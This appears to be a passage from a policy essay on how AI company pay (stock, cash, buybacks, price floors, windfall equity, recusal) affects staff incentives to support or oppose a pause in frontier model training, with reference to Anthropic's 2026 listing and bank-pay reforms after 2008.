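Nobody can observe *N* after a pause begins, though *P* is easy to look up. The obvious substitute for *N* is the price just before the pause. Owen, the hypothetical Anthropic engineer, has 60,000 shares. If a pause takes the price from $83 to $40, he gets $2.58 million under the formula. But if the price would otherwise have climbed to $124.50, the pause has cost him $5.07 million, and the payment covers only about half of that. Anthropic's shares more than tripled between February and November 2026, so its staff may find such a rise plausible.

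Pay that is neutral at the market price can still leave an optimist with a reason to oppose a pause. If Owen thinks a share is really worth $120, compensation based on $83 leaves him $2.2 million short by his own estimate. An economist might reply that $83 already includes the hope of future growth, and that Owen could put his $2.58 million into other investments with equally good prospects. That should satisfy someone who trusts the market price, but many of Anthropic's staff apparently don't, since they kept stock they could have sold in February.

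The price just before a pause may also be too low. If rumours spread for a week, part of the fall comes before the announcement. An average over the previous three months would reduce this problem, though it would lag behind a price that was rising quickly.

### Cash instead of stock

Paying people in cash is the simplest design, and critics of staff stock usually want it at least for the people who judge whether a model is safe. Paying only those evaluators in cash would cost very little. If 100 of them each get $600,000 of stock a year, replacing it would cost $60 million a year. By comparison, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of charges for its donation match in the third quarter alone. Replacing the same amount of stock for each of its 5,300 staff would cost about $3.2 billion a year,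 less than 5 percent of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Matching the stock's value on the day of the grant might not be enough to recruit people, though. Applicants have seen earlier grants rise in value, and a rival can still offer them stock. The company might have to pay much more than $600,000 or accept losing some applicants.

Switching to cash also changes only future pay. An evaluator who joined Anthropic in 2023 would still have the stock they received before the switch, which could be worth far more than all their future salary. The company would have to get them to sell that stock.

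Deciding who counts as an evaluator is also hard. One person runs the tests, another writes the report and a third decides whether to release the model. If only the testers get cash instead of stock, the leaders who read their reports still have a conflict of interest, and leaders tend to own the most stock. Paying evaluators differently would also discourage other staff from moving into evaluation. An engineer who trains models might be glad to spend a year testing them, but not if it meant giving up a year of stock grants.

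One proposal is to pay evaluators little until events prove a warning right, and then give them a huge prize. People without savings couldn't afford to take that job. If the company heeds a warning and doesn't release the model, the warning may also never be proved right, because the disaster doesn't happen.

Evaluators paid in cash lose the extra credibility that comes from issuing a warning at their own expense. The company could keep some of that credibility by paying them mostly in cash with a small amount of stock, but this would also keep a little of the conflict of interest.

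### Buybacks before a pause

A buyback gives staff cash that a pause can't reduce, but its timing matters. Suppose Anthropic decided on Monday to pause, bought its staff's shares on Tuesday at $83 and announced the pause on Wednesday. Outside shareholders would bear the loss that staff had avoided, and would probably sue. Even if no pause were planned, an unexpected buyback could alarm investors, who might take it as a sign that a pause was coming.

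A fixed timetable avoids this. For example, the company could offer to buy 5 percent of each person's vested stock every quarter, whatever the news. Someone who always accepted and received no new stock would have 44 percent of their shares left after four years. That is slow for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. If the share price rose by more than about 23 percent a year, the remaining shares would still increase in total value.

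Based on EconoTimes's figures, buying all the staff's options and restricted stock units at once would cost about $227 billion at $83 a share, after exercise costs. Anthropic's cash at the end of June and the money it raised in November come to about $249 billion. The buyback would use nearly all of that before a pause began, leaving the company little to fund its operations during one.

A cheaper option for a listed company is to let its staff sell shares to the public. Anthropic could ask its underwriters to release safety staff from the lockup early, or require these employees to sell on a schedule set in advance. OpenAI has no public market for its shares yet, so it would need buybacks or tenders with outside buyers.

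### Funds that hold many companies

Staff could also exchange their stock for a fund. The effect depends on what the fund holds. Suppose a unilateral pause takes 40 percent off Anthropic's shares, adds 5 percent to its rivals' and leaves the wider market unchanged. Suppose also that a coordinated pause takes 14 percent off every frontier AI company and 3 percent off the wider market. The table applies these illustrative figures to Owen's $4.98 million.

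| What Owen holds | Loss in a unilateral pause | Loss in a coordinated pause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stock | $1.99 million | $697,000 |
| A fund of AI companies, one fifth of it Anthropic | $199,000 | $697,000 |
| A fund of the wider market | None | $149,000 |

The AI fund removes most of the loss if Anthropic pauses alone, because its rivals' gains offset much of its fall in value. If Anthropic made up a ninth of the fund, the gains and losses would cancel. If its share were smaller, Owen would make money when Anthropic paused. But the fund does not reduce the loss from a coordinated pause, which is the only kind Anthropic has told investors it would accept.

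A fund of the wider market protects staff better in both cases. But it gives them a much smaller share of the gains if AI succeeds, so people who joined partly to get rich would like it less. An AI fund also has practical problems. OpenAI's shares aren't listed, and competition authorities might object if staff at each company owned a lot of its rivals' stock, since the companies would then have less reason to compete. Employees who sell shares to buy either fund would normally owe tax on their gains.

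### A guaranteed price during a pause

Instead of paying now, a company could promise staff a minimum price for their shares if it pauses. If Anthropic paused when the minimum was $83 and the market price was $40, it would owe Owen $43 on each of his 60,000 shares, or $2.58 million. It would owe nothing if it never paused.

The whole staff's options and restricted units come to about 2.8 billion shares, so the same promise to everyone would cost $120 billion, nearly half of the $249 billion. Options count in full because $40 is still far above their average exercise price. The share count includes some former employees' options but leaves out shares that staff own outright. Anthropic also has other commitments, almost all for computing, which had reached $895.4 billion by early November, according to Rijo, who describes them as due over the next two decades. If they were spread evenly, which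 they probably aren't, they would come to $45 billion a year.

The true bill would be higher than $120 billion, because investors would take the guarantee into account. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, so at $40 each without the guarantee, the company would be worth $720 billion. Paying staff $120 billion would lower that value and the share price, which would increase what the company owes staff. The price would settle at about $32 and the bill at about $143 billion. Outside shareholders, who would already have lost $43 a share, would lose another $8 to cover the staff's losses.

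Those shareholders could reasonably object. They might accept the guarantee if they thought it would help keep essential staff or prevent a disaster, but they would want to see it in the prospectus before they bought, and Anthropic has already sold its shares without such a guarantee.

Capping the promise at 30,000 shares per person would make it much cheaper. At a share price of $40, the bill for 5,300 employees would be at most $6.8 billion, and Owen would get $1.29 million, half of his loss. The capped guarantee would do far less for the richest staff. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that 600 early employees each have holdings of more than $100 million. Someone with exactly $100 million would lose about $52 million and get back 2.5 percent of that loss. Many of these people are probably senior, so the cap would leave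 in place the conflicts of interest that may matter most.

#### When staff would profit from a pause

A fixed floor can give staff a financial reason to want a pause. Suppose a general slump in AI stocks takes Anthropic's share price to $50. If the company then pauses, Owen can claim the $33 difference from the floor on each share, or $1.98 million in total, even if the pause doesn't lower the price any further. This would bias his judgement towards a pause and give outsiders reason to distrust his warnings.

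Setting the floor at the average price in the months before the pause, rather than at a fixed $83, removes most of this temptation. Staff would still gain if a slump came after the pause began, because they would have protection that staff at other companies lacked. The company could adjust the floor in line with rivals' share prices, so that a 20 percent fall in those prices would lower an $83 floor to $66.40. But in a coordinated pause, rivals' shares would fall for the same reason as Anthropic's, so staff would lose much of their protection, as they would with the AI fund.

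The company could also cover only part of the loss. If it covered 80 percent, Owen would bear $516,000 of the $2.58 million himself. He would have much less reason to oppose a pause than he has now, but he would still lose money if his warning led to one, so he would have no financial reason to raise a false alarm.

#### Whether the company would keep the promise

The guarantee costs the most when the company is least able to pay it. Its share price has fallen, its revenue may be shrinking, and it still has to pay for its computing contracts. If it goes bankrupt, employees have to claim what they are owed alongside other creditors. Staff who foresee this will discount the promise and still have some reason to fear a pause.

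Anthropic could make the promise credible by setting money aside in a trust that its other creditors can't claim. But the trust would need $120 billion, which the company then couldn't spend on research or computers. With the cap, the trust would need only $6.8 billion.

Now that the shares trade publicly, Owen could instead buy protection from investors in the form of a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a set price. If Anthropic's shares move by about 60 percent in a typical year, a one-year put at the current price costs around a fifth of the share price under the standard formula. Protecting all of Owen's stock would cost about $1 million a year. The cost is high because the put pays out in any crash, not only in a pause. Many listed companies also forbid their staff to hedge this way.

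#### What counts as a pause

Someone would have to decide when the guarantee applied. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining a new frontier model while it strengthened its protection against theft. Few people would call that a pause worth compensating, but a year's delay for the same reason surely would be.

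Managers who faced a $120 billion bill would have a strong reason to call every halt a delay, or to avoid halting at all. A guarantee might therefore make staff indifferent to a pause but the company more reluctant to begin one. An outside body could apply a definition written in advance, such as six months without a training run above a certain size. That would stop managers from deciding what counts as a pause, but they would still have a financial reason to avoid a long one.

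Cash pay and early share sales avoid this problem because the company has already paid by the time it considers a pause. Whoever bought the shares then bears the loss, and pausing doesn't increase the company's wage bill.

### Keeping jobs and vesting during a pause

Staff can lose their work in a pause as well as their money. A company could promise that nobody would lose their job because of a pause and that stock would keep vesting. Supporters of conditional pauses have also suggested giving researchers plenty of warning, other projects, or several years of paid leave. One proposal gives every employee a "pause role", a safety project they would join if the company stopped its capabilities work. People who run servers or clean data might hardly notice the change, so the planning could focus on the researchers.

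Paying 1,000 idle researchers $400,000 each would cost $400 million a year. Paid leave would also do more than severance pay to keep them from joining a competitor. California generally doesn't let employers stop former staff from working for a rival, but someone on paid leave is still an employee and normally can't work for one. They could still resign if the rival offered more than the leave was worth.

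Continued vesting doesn't restore the share price. After a 40 percent fall, Owen's 12,000 unvested shares would be worth about $598,000, down from $996,000. The company could make up the difference without spending cash by granting him 8,000 more shares, but this would give him a larger interest in ending the pause. If the price returned to $83 when training resumed, he would gain $664,000, compared with $398,000 without the extra grant. A cash payment of $398,000 would compensate him without increasing that incentive.

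### Stock that pays only if AI turns out well

"Windfall equity", an idea from an online discussion of evaluators' pay, would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely made the world much better. Owen can sell ordinary stock at a profit years before a disaster.

He could instead hold a claim that pays $10 million if a panel decides in 2045 that AI has turned out well. If he thinks the chance of that is 70 percent without a pause and 75 percent with one, a pause raises the claim's expected value from $7 million to $7.5 million. If the pause also delays the panel's decision by two years, the claim should earn interest for those years so that the delay itself costs him nothing.

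The result depends on whose success triggers the payment. If only Anthropic's success counts, a unilateral pause could hurt Owen financially by letting a rival succeed first. If anyone's success counts, he can support such a pause, but he also gets paid when a competitor does the work, so Anthropic would have to rely on salary and promotion to motivate him.

The panel is also a difficulty, because its members would have to judge whether the world had become much better and whether AI was responsible, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. Staff also need money for houses and children before 2045. If they could sell their claims early, they would lose the incentive the claims were meant to create, and if they couldn't, many would prefer a job that paid in ordinary stock. Windfall equity could work as a small part of someone's pay, but it seems unlikely to replace the rest.

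### What banks tried after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis led regulators to change how banks paid their staff. Critics thought bonuses had rewarded short-term profits and left others with the later losses. But owning a lot of stock had not made bank leaders careful. The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives' incentives were closely aligned with shareholders' interests did no better in the crisis than other banks, and may have done worse. The chief executives lost heavily on their own shares, so they had presumably not seen the crisis coming.

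European rules make banks defer a large part of senior staff's bonuses for several years and pay much of it in shares or similar instruments. The bank can cancel the deferred pay if the profits behind it turn out to be illusory, which suits problems that take years to appear. Copying these rules directly at AI companies would give staff a stronger financial reason to oppose a pause, because they would have to hold their stock for longer.

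Debt-like pay is more promising. Suppose Anthropic owed Owen a fixed $4.98 million in five years, instead of giving him shares. A 40 percent fall in the share price would cost him nothing unless the company could no longer pay its debts. A short pause would therefore put little of his pay at risk, but he would still lose the money if the company collapsed after a disaster.

In 2010 the Squam Lake Group, a group of financial economists, proposed something similar for large banks. Each bank would hold back part of its senior managers' pay for several years as a fixed sum and cancel it if the bank failed or needed a government rescue. An AI company could instead cancel the pay after a serious safety failure and state that a pause would not be grounds for cancellation. However, staff would then have a reason to hide an incident that might cancel their pay, so somebody outside the company would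 have to investigate.

Swiss banks have used a stronger version. UBS pays part of its bonuses in notional bonds that lose all their value if the bank's capital falls below a set level. Similar awards at Credit Suisse did not prevent its collapse in March 2023, though staff lost them as designed.

Other evidence is somewhat more encouraging. When American companies had to disclose their chief executives' pensions and deferred pay in 2007, Chenyang Wei and David Yermack found that bond prices rose and share prices fell at companies where these debt-like holdings were large. Investors apparently expected these executives to take fewer risks. Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna found that Britain's pay rules were associated with lower risk at its banks, but also with more chief executives leaving. These results suggest that the form of pay can change behaviour, and that some people leave when their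 pay becomes less attractive. But they concern top executives and ordinary business risk, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers deciding whether to pause development.

### Divestment and recusal

Governments often deal with conflicts of interest by having officials sell the asset or stay out of the decision (recusal). A US criminal law bars federal officials from taking part in particular matters that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child, though some can get a waiver. Exemptions cover diversified funds and small holdings, in many cases up to $15,000 of a listed company's stock. At $83 a share, $15,000 equals about 180 Anthropic shares.

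Government officials who have to sell stock can postpone the capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. Henry Paulson used this rule in 2006, when he sold nearly $500 million of Goldman Sachs stock to become Treasury Secretary. Staff at AI companies don't get this deferral. If Congress offered it to people who evaluate dangerous models, they could swap their stock for a market fund without a large tax bill. The government would lose only some of the revenue, because they would owe the tax when they sold the fund.

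Recusal is harder at an AI company because almost everyone who understands the models owns stock. If they all stepped aside, few competent people would be left. The company could instead have engineers with stock run the tests and explain the results, and have people without stock make the decision. Biased engineers could still mislead the decision-makers, for example by treating an ambiguous result as reassuring. An outside team paid in cash could check the most important tests.

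Anthropic already has some of this structure at the top. Its prospectus describes the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested", but that description doesn't cover the directors they choose. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. Barring the committee's members from owning company stock would extend the trustees' financial independence to some board members.

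### Anthropic's promise to plan its finances for a pause

In 2023 Anthropic made a commitment that would have supported many of these designs. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long delay before release, if either proved necessary. Customers would keep access to existing models during a pause. The promise concerned the company's ability to survive a pause and didn't mention compensating staff for a fall in their stock, but a company with reserves could at least keep paying them.

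A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" and to letting staff report breaches anonymously. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, a board member quoted by Semafor favored flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has sections on recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. None of its headings is about paying for a pause, though a promise to finance one would have little force without a commitment to pause.

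By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the listing. But its computing commitments are several times its cash.

The length of those commitments affects how easily a company could pause. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and that this was a main reason for its $567 million operating loss. Investors would probably like it to replace these contracts with cheaper long ones. A company planning for a pause might choose to keep some of them despite the extra cost, because it could let them expire when training stopped.

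According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in a November amendment to the prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. If that happened, staff would have to judge how dangerous the progress was while most of their stock was still locked up.

No frontier AI company has publicly adopted pay that stays the same in a pause. Some have taken partial steps. Anthropic has trustees who hold no stock, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have run share buybacks. The buybacks were meant to give staff cash, and participants could keep most of their shares. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Any of them could add a rule that the people who approve a dangerous model must first sell their stock. At Google or Meta, those people could sell within days of their shares vesting.
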